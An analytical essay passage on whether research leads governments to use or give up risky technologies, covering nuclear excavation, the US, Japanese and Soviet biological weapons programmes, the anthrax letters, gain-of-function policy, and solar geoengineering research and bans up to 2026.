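Arms control ended the Soviet programme, not any new finding about storage or mapping. Mikhail Gorbachev suspended all Soviet nuclear tests in 1985. The peaceful explosions resumed in 1987, but the last took place in September 1988. By then the public had lived through Chernobyl and could complain more freely. The United States had long held that a complete test ban must also cover peaceful explosions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explains that a country setting them off would at least appear to be learning things useful for weapons.

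### Which conditions differed

In both countries, all the researchers had something to gain from nuclear excavation. The AEC both promoted and ran Plowshare, and the Soviet ministry that made nuclear weapons also supplied the peaceful explosives. The American engineers had the least to gain, because the army could have dug a canal with or without nuclear explosives. Neither government set conditions for stopping its program before starting it.

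The two countries differed in who made the decisions and what they published. In the United States, the AEC had to persuade Congress, the State Department, the president and a temporary commission with no stake in Plowshare's survival. Soviet ministries that wanted explosions dealt with the ministry that supplied them, and no independent body is known to have reviewed the results in public. The AEC played down bad news, but outsiders could read the temporary commission's 1,074-page report and much of the test data. Soviet scientists presented some results at conferences abroad but told people living near the explosions very little.

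Both countries gave up on digging canals with nuclear explosives within about a year of each other, after similar trouble with slopes and fallout. Since a secretive Soviet weapons ministry and an American commission reached the same decision, the condition of the ground probably mattered more than the differences between the institutions. The Soviet engineers stopped only after seeing a trench fail, whereas the Americans stopped without firing any explosives in Panama.

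Institutions seem to have mattered more underground, where the technology partly worked and the harm was easier to hide. The AEC set off explosions to release natural gas in 1967, 1969 and 1973, with companies paying most of the cost of the last two. The gas from the first contained radioactive tritium, but the other two went ahead. American regulators would not let the companies sell the gas. The Nevada National Security Site reports that by 1974 the work had cost about $82 million, and that 25 years of production would have recovered at most 40% of it. Investors lost interest, and the government closed Plowshare soon afterwards, in 1975 or 1977 depending on the account. The Soviet ministries had no private investors and no customers who could refuse the gas. Soviet engineers were still setting off explosions in oil and gas fields ten years after the Americans had stopped. However, a comparison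 of two such different countries cannot separate the effect of independent review from that of markets or free speech.

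## Biological weapons and research on dangerous pathogens

Nuclear excavation never worked well enough to show whether a government would leave a successful technology unused. Biological weapons are a harder test, because American field trials in the 1960s indicated that they could infect people across a city-sized area. The United States gave them up within a few years. Japan had already used them in China, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly built the largest programme in history.

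### The American programme

The American biological weapons programme grew out of a mistaken fear of Germany. The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker explains in *Biological warfare*, his review of a history by Ed Regis in Issues in Science and Technology, that Britain began offensive work in 1934 because it feared a German biological attack. Hitler had little interest in such weapons, and German scientists never produced a practical one. Canada followed in 1940 and the United States in 1942. The Americans opened their main laboratory at Camp Detrick, Maryland, in 1943. In spring 1944, Winston Churchill asked them for 500,000 anthrax bombs to use if Germany attacked first. They built a factory in Indiana, but it was not yet ready when the war ended.

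Tucker attributes the programme's survival after the war to bureaucratic momentum and fear of covert attack. Scientists exposed thousands of animals to disease in trials on land and at sea. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified papers, quotes the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin's description of tests in which vaccinated soldiers, all Seventh-day Adventist volunteers, sat strapped to chairs in the Utah desert while an infectious cloud blew over them. Elsewhere, staff released harmless substitutes in the New York subway and at an airport in Washington. In the largest trials, in the Pacific in the mid-1960s, aircraft released bacteria upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys. Tucker says these trials showed that an attack on a whole city was feasible.

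The arsenal was less impressive than the trials. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's secret report *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the armed forces had only eight aircraft dispensers for these weapons and no missiles ready to carry them. The programme cost $36.4 million a year, and its research budget had been shrinking since 1964. By 1969 the United States had a working weapon and a small stockpile, but it would have needed to spend more before it could fight a biological war.

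### What the 1969 review found

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the government's chemical and biological programmes to grow. President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered one in May. The Pentagon was late with its contribution, so Kissinger extended the deadline to October, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In the meantime officials stopped replacing the biological stocks, which decay.

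The reviewers disagreed about what the field trials had shown. National Security Council staff, in a summary for senior officials, called biological weapons relatively uncontrollable and unreliable. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed uncertain control as an argument against keeping lethal biological weapons, but added in a footnote that the tests suggested they could be controlled except in a strategic attack. When Nixon announced his decision, he called the effects of biological weapons unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and said they could cause global epidemics.

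Tucker considers these reasons "demonstrably false". The trials had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions, and none of the diseases in the American stockpile spread from person to person. He is right that Nixon's warning about global epidemics described these weapons poorly. But a trial over open sea in a steady breeze cannot show what would happen over an enemy city in changeable weather, and the interdepartmental group thought the effects of weather and terrain were still quite uncertain for some agents.

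Their results had little influence on the decision. Biological weapons take days to make anyone ill, so they are of little use on a battlefield. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, they would have added little to the damage already done by nuclear weapons. National Security Council staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They would also be of little use for retaliation, because American officials might recognise an attack and respond in kind too late to achieve anything. The interdepartmental group listed arguments on both sides about deterrence. Keeping lethal biological weapons could help discourage other countries from using theirs, but it did not seem necessary for deterring a strategic biological attack.

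The staff summary gave four options, ranging from a full biological arsenal to defensive research only. Laird's office recommended defensive research only, and every agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. When the council met on 18 November, it mostly discussed chemical weapons, which suggests the biological question was nearly settled. Nixon renounced biological weapons a week later.

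### Which reason mattered most

The same review also covered chemical weapons, and Nixon's decision to keep them suggests that public pressure was not the deciding reason he gave up biological ones. Public anger was mostly about chemicals. In 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah had gone wrong and killed thousands of sheep, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* defined the purpose of chemical weapons as deterring other countries from using them and retaliating if that failed. The Pentagon believed that chemical weapons, unlike biological ones, were useful in a war in Europe.

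The government therefore seems to have chosen which weapons to give up based on their low military value, while public pressure explains why it looked at the question in 1969. Tucker suspects that Nixon also hoped to distract critics from Vietnam and keep the option of modernising the chemical arsenal. Nixon certainly noticed the political benefit. According to Wampler, he had Kissinger remind White House staff the day after the announcement that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

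The prospect of a treaty also helped the case for renunciation. Britain had proposed a convention against biological weapons that summer, and of the four options, only defensive research would have allowed the United States to support it. But officials treated this more as an advantage of renunciation than as a reason for it. One of the interdepartmental group's arguments for the convention was that if the United States was giving up lethal biological weapons anyway, it would gain by getting other countries to promise the same.

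It is harder to judge whether fear of proliferation influenced Nixon, because the main policy papers do not show that it did. Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared hostile poorer countries would acquire a cheap "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon was deliberately misleading those countries when he suggested that the weapons were useless. The interdepartmental group warned that countries with little modern industry could acquire a crude biological capability cheaply, but it did not list this among its arguments against keeping lethal weapons.

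Tucker's theory offers an explanation for why the United States renounced biological weapons after encouraging research results. In the example of the 1,000 risky options, a good result made a government more likely to use a technology. But the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and its enemies had the most to gain from a much cheaper weapon that could kill a city's population, so proof that such a weapon worked was unwelcome. The review considered whether the United States needed the weapons, which was a separate question from whether they worked, which the trials had answered.

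### How hard a test it was

Giving up a weapon of doubtful value is a small sacrifice. The programme also had less momentum than one might expect after 25 years, because its budget was small and falling and it had few defenders outside the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon then planned to hand over its biological laboratories at Detrick and its production plant in Arkansas to the health department, and part of Detrick became a cancer research centre. BASF's managers had looked for new uses for idle plants and ended up making petrol for the Nazis, so a government that wants to end a programme may do well to choose the new uses for its facilities itself.

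The restraint was in one respect more impressive, because the United States had biological weapons ready during a war in which they might have been useful. National Security Council staff could think of only one situation in which incapacitating biological weapons might give the country a significant advantage: a first strike on an unprepared "third world" enemy that could not escalate. The war in Vietnam was rather like that, and the United States had not formally ruled out using incapacitating weapons first. It used tear gas and herbicides there on a large scale, but there is no good evidence that it used biological weapons against people.

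Nixon's order also left some biological weapons capacity in place. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had violated the ban by keeping a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. For five years, no outsider had noticed that the agency was breaking the president's public promise. According to Wampler, the CIA had long worked with Detrick on poisons for assassinating foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro.

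### Japan's use in China

Japan's programme is the clearest case of research that led to use. In 1932 Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, set out to turn diseases into weapons. He persuaded his superiors to create a secret establishment in occupied Manchuria, known as Unit 731, where his staff experimented on prisoners and killed them. In 1940 Japanese aircraft spread plague over Chinese towns and villages, causing outbreaks. Estimates of deaths from the Japanese attacks range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

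Unit 731 met none of the four conditions for research that can restrain use. Ishii promoted the weapons, ran the experiments and helped to lead the attacks, so nobody independent controlled the move from research to use. His results were secret, and his career depended on success. Research continued until the end of the war, even though the Japanese army had reportedly infected thousands of its own soldiers during a 1942 campaign in eastern China. George Merck, an adviser to the American secretary of war, wrote in a postwar note held by the National Academies that the Japanese had pursued the work with energy and ingenuity, and had field-tested their weapons and methods of sabotage.

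Japan was also fighting China, which could not retaliate in kind, and the Japanese army was already killing Chinese civilians in large numbers. As with the atomic bomb, a government willing to kill civilians on that scale had little reason to hold back a new weapon. Research enabled Japan to make biological weapons, but the army's treatment of the Chinese explains much of Japan's willingness to use them.

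Rivals had only a limited influence on Ishii. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was meant to deter the use of biological weapons in war by banning it, but historians report that Ishii, an ambitious doctor, took the ban as evidence that the weapons must be effective.

Ishii's work in turn helped the Americans, who gave him immunity from prosecution after the war in exchange for the data from his human experiments. Yet in 1969 the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group told the president's advisers that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had used biological weapons in modern times, even though twenty years earlier the Soviet Union had publicly tried some of the Japanese officers responsible for using them. The American government had lost sight of the best evidence about how such weapons come to be used because it had bargained for the research and kept quiet about where it came from.

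### The Soviet programme after the ban

The Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme since 1928 when it became one of the first countries to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Within two years of signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid an enlarged weapons programme and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

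Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too. Wampler thinks the discovery of the CIA's stock probably helped motivate the Soviet programme, but the discovery came in 1975, after the expansion had begun, so it can only have confirmed a suspicion. Earlier evidence for that suspicion included a 1964 statement by a retired head of the American programme that spreading disease over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of western Europe. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false information that the United States, which had given up its biological weapons, was secretly continuing its programme after 1969.

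Defensive research added to the suspicion. The interdepartmental group listed several arguments for a purely defensive programme, including that nobody could interpret it as preparation for war. But the group also accepted that defensive research requires some offensive work, since scientists have to know what they are defending against, and Nixon's order allowed such work. To the Soviets, an American laboratory studying how to stop an anthrax attack looked much like one planning an attack. Because some of the work was secret, the Americans could not prove that it was defensive.

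Regis calls Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons naive because the Soviet Union ignored the treaty that followed. Tucker replies that many more countries would probably have sought the weapons if the United States had kept its own. Neither claim can be tested. But US officials thought the weapons were nearly worthless, so giving them up was worthwhile even if it influenced only a few governments.

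The Soviet Union is not known to have used its biological weapons on a large scale either, despite having far more of them than the Americans did. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons, which reduced the temptation to use biological ones and made retaliation more frightening. Japan had no nuclear weapons when it used biological weapons in 1940. Nuclear weapons cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain produced a crude anthrax weapon for use against German livestock during the Second World War and never used it. Still, these cases suggest that a government can keep a working capacity unused for decades. The people and materials involved may still pose a risk during that time. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost their pay, and Western governments funded civilian research partly to stop them from selling their skills.

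### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In December, Wampler noted that federal scientists had found similarities between the anthrax in the letters and that of the old American weapons programme, and that suspicion had fallen on people connected with the programme.

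The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick. He was innocent, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million. By then, investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the same laboratory who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years. Ivins killed himself that July, before prosecutors could charge him. The government closed the case in 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

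No court ever tested this conclusion. At the FBI's request, a National Academies committee reviewed the scientific evidence and reported in 2011 that science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. Genetic tests had linked the letters to a flask that Ivins looked after. The committee found the results consistent with the FBI's account but thought the Justice Department had overstated how conclusive they were, because the match might have other explanations. It did not assess the rest of the case, such as the long nights Ivins had spent alone in the laboratory, so its report neither confirmed his guilt nor cleared him.

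If the FBI was right about Ivins, a laboratory that existed to protect Americans from anthrax gave him the material, skill and privacy to attack them. Prosecutors suggested, but never proved, that he wanted to rescue a struggling vaccine programme. That motive would make him an extreme example of people defending the research they depend on. Even if the FBI was wrong, the letters contained a strain that American defence researchers commonly used. In either case, the restraint shown by presidents and generals since 1969 did not prevent the attack, because a government's decision not to use a weapon does not bind everyone who knows how to use it.

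The government responded by greatly expanding defensive research, and its annual spending on biological defence rose from under $1 billion to several billion. By 2008, according to a commission set up by Congress, nearly 15,000 people had clearance to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of deliberately misusing that access (an invented figure), the chance of at least one attack would be about 1.5% a year, or 14% over a decade. Halving the number of people, or halving each person's chance of misuse through better vetting, would roughly halve the risk. Neither would necessarily be wise if it kept the country from developing a vaccine it later needed. But anyone planning a defensive programme should weigh this risk against the benefits, and the risk is greater in a larger programme.

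### Making pathogens more dangerous

Some research with no connection to weapons carries a similar risk. In gain-of-function experiments, scientists give an organism new abilities. Most of these experiments are harmless, and the dispute is about those that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape vaccines and treatments.

Research on dangerous pathogens became the subject of a public argument in 2011, after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever spread from one person to another. The US government had funded both teams. That December, a government advisory board asked the teams to publish their conclusions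 without the details that would let others repeat the work.

Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012, much as biologists had over recombinant DNA in the 1970s. A meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication, and the American board changed its mind in March after seeing revised papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper but only 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both came out within three months. The pause was planned for 60 days and lasted a year, but by the time it ended, the methods were in print and the experiments were ready to resume.

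Accidents at American government laboratories in 2014 led to the next restriction. Staff mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on SARS and MERS, two diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause affected about twenty projects, though officials soon let some continue. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals. By 2019 the department had approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier so, as with iron fertilisation, the work had been delayed more than deterred.

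### Benefits and the critics' reply

Supporters say health officials can learn from these experiments which changes in a wild virus to worry about. If a dangerous change appears in poultry, officials can cull the birds sooner, and manufacturers can choose better strains for vaccine stockpiles. Researchers can also check whether existing drugs would work against a virus that has not yet evolved. Fouchier and Kawaoka also argued that the experiments gave governments more reason to prepare. Some scientists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread through the air between mammals, and the results made that doubt much harder to maintain.

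The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani disputed most of this in 2014. The same genetic change can have different effects in different strains, so a result from one laboratory virus may not predict how a wild one will behave. Surveillance is patchy, and officials often receive samples too late to act on them. The 2009 flu pandemic came from a different type of virus and started in pigs, while experts were watching birds in Asia. Manufacturers made the vaccine from the pandemic virus itself. Lipsitch and Galvani argued that safer methods, including work on viruses that cannot spread, could provide most of the benefits.

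They also estimated that, at the accident rate of similar American laboratories, ten laboratories working for ten years would have nearly a 20% chance of infecting at least one staff member, who might then start a pandemic. Fouchier replied with a calculation for his own laboratory that accounted for its extra precautions, and concluded that an accident there would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Precautions surely make some difference, but no one has enough experience to justify such a figure, and it depends on every safeguard working roughly as planned. The critics' estimate has the opposite weakness, because they applied an average accident rate to some of the best-protected laboratories in the world.

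The benefits are more uncertain than either estimate. The ferret experiments have helped scientists interpret changes in wild flu viruses, but it is hard to name an outbreak they prevented. Nobody is known to have used the published methods to cause harm. Fourteen years is too short to settle much about the benefits or the harms, because both sides are concerned with pandemics, which are rare.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

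Covid-19 made the argument political. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory in Wuhan, but President Trump and many of his supporters believe it came from the laboratory. In May 2025 he ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight. He also suspended federal funding for such work elsewhere until the White House produced a new policy, due within 120 days. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, then identified dozens of projects for possible suspension, including some on tuberculosis.

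The new federal policy on gain-of-function research was issued more than ten months late. It is dated 20 July 2026 and replaces 2024 rules that relied mainly on lists of pathogens, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). It covers research on any biological agent that could produce specified dangerous results with serious consequences for society, including results the researchers did not intend. The government will not fund work that it classifies as dangerous gain-of-function research.

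Research that might fall into the forbidden category can still get funding after a review of its risks and benefits, a plan to reduce the risks, and an assessment by an independent body serving the whole government. Institutions must check all their life sciences research, including work that nobody considers dangerous. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

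The independent body improves on a system in which the health department both funded research and decided whether it was too dangerous. Making institutions monitor the results as well as the proposals also gives officials a chance to stop an experiment that turns out worse than expected. But the policy relies on federal funding for its force. An institution that receives federal funds must monitor some of its privately funded research too, whereas a company or foreign laboratory that takes no American money has little to lose by ignoring the rules. Some scientists may move their work to such places, where fewer people would know about it.

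The wide definition could also lead a cautious university to drop a useful project to avoid a penalty. Tuberculosis researchers, for example, routinely study drug resistance because patients already have resistant infections. Regulators may be overcautious too, as with nuclear power. According to Mondaq, agencies have up to 120 days to explain how they will apply the policy, which gives them until November 2026. Their guidance will determine how much of the disputed research the government has stopped.

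## Solar radiation modification research and its restrictions since 2021

Nobody has used solar radiation modification (SRM) on a large scale, so for now one can only ask whether research has brought its use closer. Since 2021, campaigners and governments have stopped several experiments and banned others. Meanwhile, funding has grown, and a company has started to develop a complete system for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI).

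### British research stops and restarts

In their 2021 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Bodansky and Parker offer Britain as evidence against a slippery slope from research to deployment. In 2009 a major Royal Society report on climate intervention recommended spending £100 million on research in Britain. A parliamentary committee held an inquiry, and public funders paid for three projects. One was SPICE, whose leader cancelled its balloon test in 2012. All three projects had ended by 2014, and the government did not renew them. British politicians also did not treat SRM as a substitute for cutting emissions, which fell by more than 30% between the Royal Society's report and the essay.

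This was a reasonable example in 2021, but never a demanding test. The three projects together cost a few million pounds, far less than the Royal Society had wanted. A programme that small has hardly any momentum, so ending it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to end a large one.

Research has also resumed. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund risky research, announced Exploring Climate Cooling, a programme worth about £57 million. According to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, it will support five small outdoor experiments. The plans include pumping seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it, spraying salt water to brighten clouds, and carrying a little mineral dust into the stratosphere under a balloon and bringing it back. None of the five would release particles into the stratosphere. ARIA planned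 them under its own internal rules.

British SRM research has therefore followed the same course as iron fertilisation, stopping for about a decade and then returning with more funding. This is little evidence of a slippery slope, because the earlier projects did not sustain the research, and it took a new agency and further warming to revive it. Some of the expertise did carry over, since Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer who worked on SPICE, leads the ARIA balloon project. The government says it does not favour deploying SRM and has no plans to, so two rounds of research have not visibly changed its position on use.

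### Experiments that did not go ahead

Bodansky and Parker were defending SCoPEx, a Harvard plan to release a small amount of reflective dust, probably calcium carbonate, from a balloon and measure its effect on the surrounding air. Harvard planned to fly the balloon from northern Sweden in June 2021 to test the equipment, without releasing any dust. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Saami, the Indigenous people of the region, objected. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that the Saami argued the plan violated their philosophy towards the Earth and did nothing about the causes of climate change. Harvard's advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the flight never took place. Harvard abandoned the experiment in March 2024.

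In January 2022 a group of academics published an open letter calling for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. Under the agreement, governments would promise not to fund the technology's development, permit outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy it. Hundreds of academics have signed the letter. Their main argument is that no fair and effective global system for controlling SRM is possible under present politics. Atmospheric experiments could not refute this argument, because it is about institutions. No treaty has followed, though *Recenti sviluppi della geoingegneria evidenziano i pericoli della normalizzazione* (Church, 2026) reports that African ministers have made a series of decisions in favour of non-use.

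Later that year Luke Iseman, the founder of Make Sunsets, launched two balloons from Baja California, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. He had not asked the Mexican government for permission, and he had no instruments to show where the gas went. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would ban SRM experiments, citing the lack of notice or consent and an existing international moratorium on geoengineering. The launches, which had little or no scientific purpose, had closed Mexico to careful researchers too. The company continued to operate in the United States, but selling "cooling credits" has not made it financially secure. It had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026).

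In April 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began spraying fine sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to see how the particles spread. They were studying how to brighten clouds but did not try to alter any. The city stopped them within weeks, and the council voted in June not to let them resume. Consultants the city hired had found that the spray posed no measurable health risk. Marcus reports that residents were angry because nobody had consulted them. Some residents suspected that the spraying was a first step, and records that journalists obtained the following year showed that the team had hoped to go on to a far larger test over the open ocean.

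Governments also failed to agree on how to study SRM. At the UN Environment Assembly in early 2024, Switzerland proposed an expert group to gather information about it. Some governments thought this would help them make decisions. Others, particularly in Africa, feared it would make SRM respectable and wanted the resolution to support non-use. Switzerland withdrew the proposal, the second resolution on SRM to fail at the assembly (Lazard, 2026, *Planetary Power*).

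### What the bans responded to

Tennessee banned solar radiation modification (SRM) in April 2024, forbidding anyone to release substances into the air to affect the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida followed in June 2025. It made a similar offence a felony, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, and required airports to report aircraft carrying equipment for such releases.

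Many supporters of these laws believed the "chemtrail" theory, that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals the government or others release in secret. The trails are mostly ice, which forms when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. One Tennessee senator told colleagues he had photographs of X shapes in the sky above his house. The Florida law's sponsor said senators regularly received complaints about chemtrails. Researchers have raised real questions about SRM's effects on the ozone layer and rainfall, but these played little visible part in either debate.

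The existence of research may have mattered more than its results. Legislators wrote in the preamble to the Tennessee bill that the federal government might conduct geoengineering experiments over the state. The White House had published an outline for SRM research the previous summer, as Congress had ordered. If the outline helped prompt the ban, research made use less likely by alarming people, without anyone finding a flaw in the technology. None of the three main views allows for this possibility.

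A ban of this kind applies to good and bad proposals alike, so in the example of the 1,000 risky options, it would cut harmful and harmless uses by the same proportion. Such laws apply whatever researchers find, whether or not the findings are the kind of objections that concern Andow. They also do little to prevent deployment, because aircraft could take off elsewhere and the wind would carry their particles over Tennessee.

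In December 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers reviewed the evidence and recommended a moratorium on deploying solar radiation modification (SRM). Church, who campaigns for a permanent ban at the Center for International Environmental Law, reports that the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, also called for a moratorium in April 2026 because of the risks to the climate, the environment, security and geopolitics. In May 2026 the UN Environment Programme published a working paper which concluded that the science does not support SRM as a viable climate solution, but called for more research. Church thinks this call risks making SRM look legitimate.

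So the bodies that consulted the evidence restricted use and left research open, while those that stopped experiments did so because of a lack of consent, a principle or a mistaken belief. Lack of consent is a good reason to stop an experiment, and the Alameda team could have avoided the problem by asking for it, but it isn't a finding about the technology. Better experiments could not have answered the Saami objection, and they will not persuade people who believe the spraying began years ago.

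### Funding since 2007

Meanwhile, funding for SRM research grew. The field received $340 million from 2007 to 2025, about half of it public, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. That averages roughly $18 million a year. In 2025 alone, commercial and philanthropic sources provided over $60 million, more than three times the yearly average from all sources.

Stardust Solutions may account for most of that jump. The company announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million, on top of an earlier $15 million. If the 2025 figure includes this round, the rest of the private money that year was fairly small, and the jump does not show that many companies and foundations entered the field.

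### Stardust's plans

Yanai Yedvab and Amyad Spector, two physicists who had worked for the Israeli government, founded Stardust in 2023 with Eli Waxman, a professor of physics. Meyer (2025), in *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*, describes a staff of about 25 and plans for a particle factory, a fleet of aircraft and equipment for tracking the particles. Lowercarbon Capital, an American venture capital firm, led the $60 million funding round. Yedvab said that the system could be ready by the end of the decade but that governments would decide whether to use it.

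The company's own documents make a more explicit case for governments to use SRM, although Stardust says it is offering them a choice. In an open letter in April 2026, Stardust (2026) argued that people should stop asking whether to research SRM and start asking what a safe version would look like. The accompanying white paper, *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026), opens with the claim that SRM may be the only way to limit warming in the coming decades.

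In May Stardust revealed that its particles were half-micron spheres of amorphous silica, a common food additive. It is also developing a version with a calcium carbonate core. *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials* (Geoengineering News, 2026) collects the summaries of seven papers, including one on making the silica in bulk. Producers make about 100 tonnes of such material a year. The paper estimates that a plant making 250,000 tonnes a year could be running in about five years, and that output could reach a million tonnes a year two years later, in about 2033. A system that was "ready" in 2030 would therefore not have enough particles to cool the planet much.

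The study puts the cost at about $5 a kilogram, or $5 billion a year for a million tonnes annually. Reflecting about 1% of sunlight would take ten million tonnes a year, which would cost $50 billion at the same price, though the study projects some savings. Keith's case against lock-in relied on governments having many suppliers, but Stardust is seeking patents on its particles, so a government that chose them might have only one supplier.

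In 2023, Stardust gave investors a presentation that envisaged full deployment as early as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, according to *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026). Stardust says this no longer reflects its thinking. In their paper on coordination between states, Yahav and colleagues call deployment premature and propose four phases of testing: tiny releases, joint trials by two or three countries, larger trials that rehearse the rules, and finally tests large enough to affect the climate. But they say this means "waiting on deployment, not waiting on the development of capabilities and practices". By the start of the last phase, the organisation running the tests would have a charter, staff, funding and the power to buy equipment.

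That organisation would have most of the capacity needed for deployment before it learned the most important facts. Waxman and colleagues concede that laboratory work and small field experiments cannot show how the climate would respond to global SAI. Natural variation could also hide the effects for years after deployment began. The early phases could show that a particle clumped together or damaged ozone, but a serious effect on the monsoon might go unnoticed until the aircraft were flying regularly.

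Stardust meets few of the conditions that should help research restrain use. Its researchers stand to gain from deployment. Governments would make the final decision, but Politico's *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* reports that the company has been lobbying US lawmakers and hopes governments will pay for its technology. Yahav and colleagues say no large test should go ahead unless the earlier phases have demonstrated safety, but they do not say who would judge this.

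Stardust's record on publication is mixed. Yedvab once told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that publishing all the company's research "without any exception" was critical. Stardust then made outside scientists sign non-disclosure agreements before they could study its technology. It has since released many details. In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, a collection of expert reactions, Keith praised some of the work, while the climate scientist Daniele Visioni warned that a company that is not fully open about its aims and funding could hide negative results.

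Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026) reports that Yedvab has also said Stardust will run no field tests until specific rules exist for them. Yet the company planned a test for as early as April 2026 in which aircraft at 18 kilometres would draw in stratospheric air and expose particles to it on board. Stardust presumably doesn't count this as a field test because nothing would escape. The test falls somewhere between a laboratory experiment and a field test under the definition used for the four stages, and a company that writes its own rules can choose how to classify it.

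### A more public field

By late 2026 people were discussing SRM much more openly. According to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026), Keith told the panel in September that 25 years of research had found no "showstopper" and that the harms looked small compared with the benefits. He meant fairly small amounts of cooling, balanced between the hemispheres, and acknowledged legitimate concerns about governance. The head of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a large American environmental group, sat on the same panel.

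Keith's claim challenges the view that research deters use. If he is right, researchers with plenty of incentive to find a fatal flaw in SRM have spent a quarter of a century looking for one, and their work has made SRM look better. But most of them used computer models, and nobody has tested how the real climate would respond to years of SAI, so his verdict is much less reassuring about dangers that models can't reveal.

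The next month, more than 250 people from six continents attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that the researchers, campaigners and funders there remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit, organised the meeting through a programme on climate emergencies. The programme's director, Joshua Elliott, told Heatmap that the world had already passed every reasonable threshold for a safe climate future, and that Trump's second election had been a "nail in the coffin".

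Politicians may also be growing more open to SRM. In *Derrière les portes closes, la politique de géo-ingénierie solaire se déplace*, Hiar (2026) reports that two former government insiders said in September that American and European policymakers were considering SRM but were not ready to say so publicly. One of them, Cynthia Scharf, formerly of the UN, partly credited mainstream environmental groups that had begun calling for research. This is second-hand evidence about private conversations, and considering SRM is far from choosing it, but the report fits Tang's account of normalisation.

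### A constituency, or work driven elsewhere

These events can be read in two ways. One reading is that a research constituency is forming, much as Jamieson predicted, with its own companies, conferences and lobbyists. The other is that campaigners blocked open experiments at universities and so left the field to private firms, which are harder to supervise.

The origins of Stardust, a company that wants to sell solar radiation modification technology, support the idea of a constituency. Its founders told Meyer that two documents changed their thinking. One was the National Academies' 2021 report, which recommended a cautious federal research programme but said it should be only a minor part of American climate science. The other was a 1997 newspaper article in which Edward Teller, the physicist who had promoted the nuclear harbour in Alaska, argued that reflecting sunlight would be far cheaper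 than cutting emissions.

But advocates of research do not agree about use. Keith and Visioni, who have both spent years asking for more research, said in a joint article that they were increasingly concerned about private companies building the technology. Keith told Meyer that companies tend to overstate benefits and understate risks because they have to sell their product. Pressure to deploy is more likely to come from investors, who may not share Yedvab's willingness to wait for governments. In Temple's *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner says that financial pressure could "drive the timelines".

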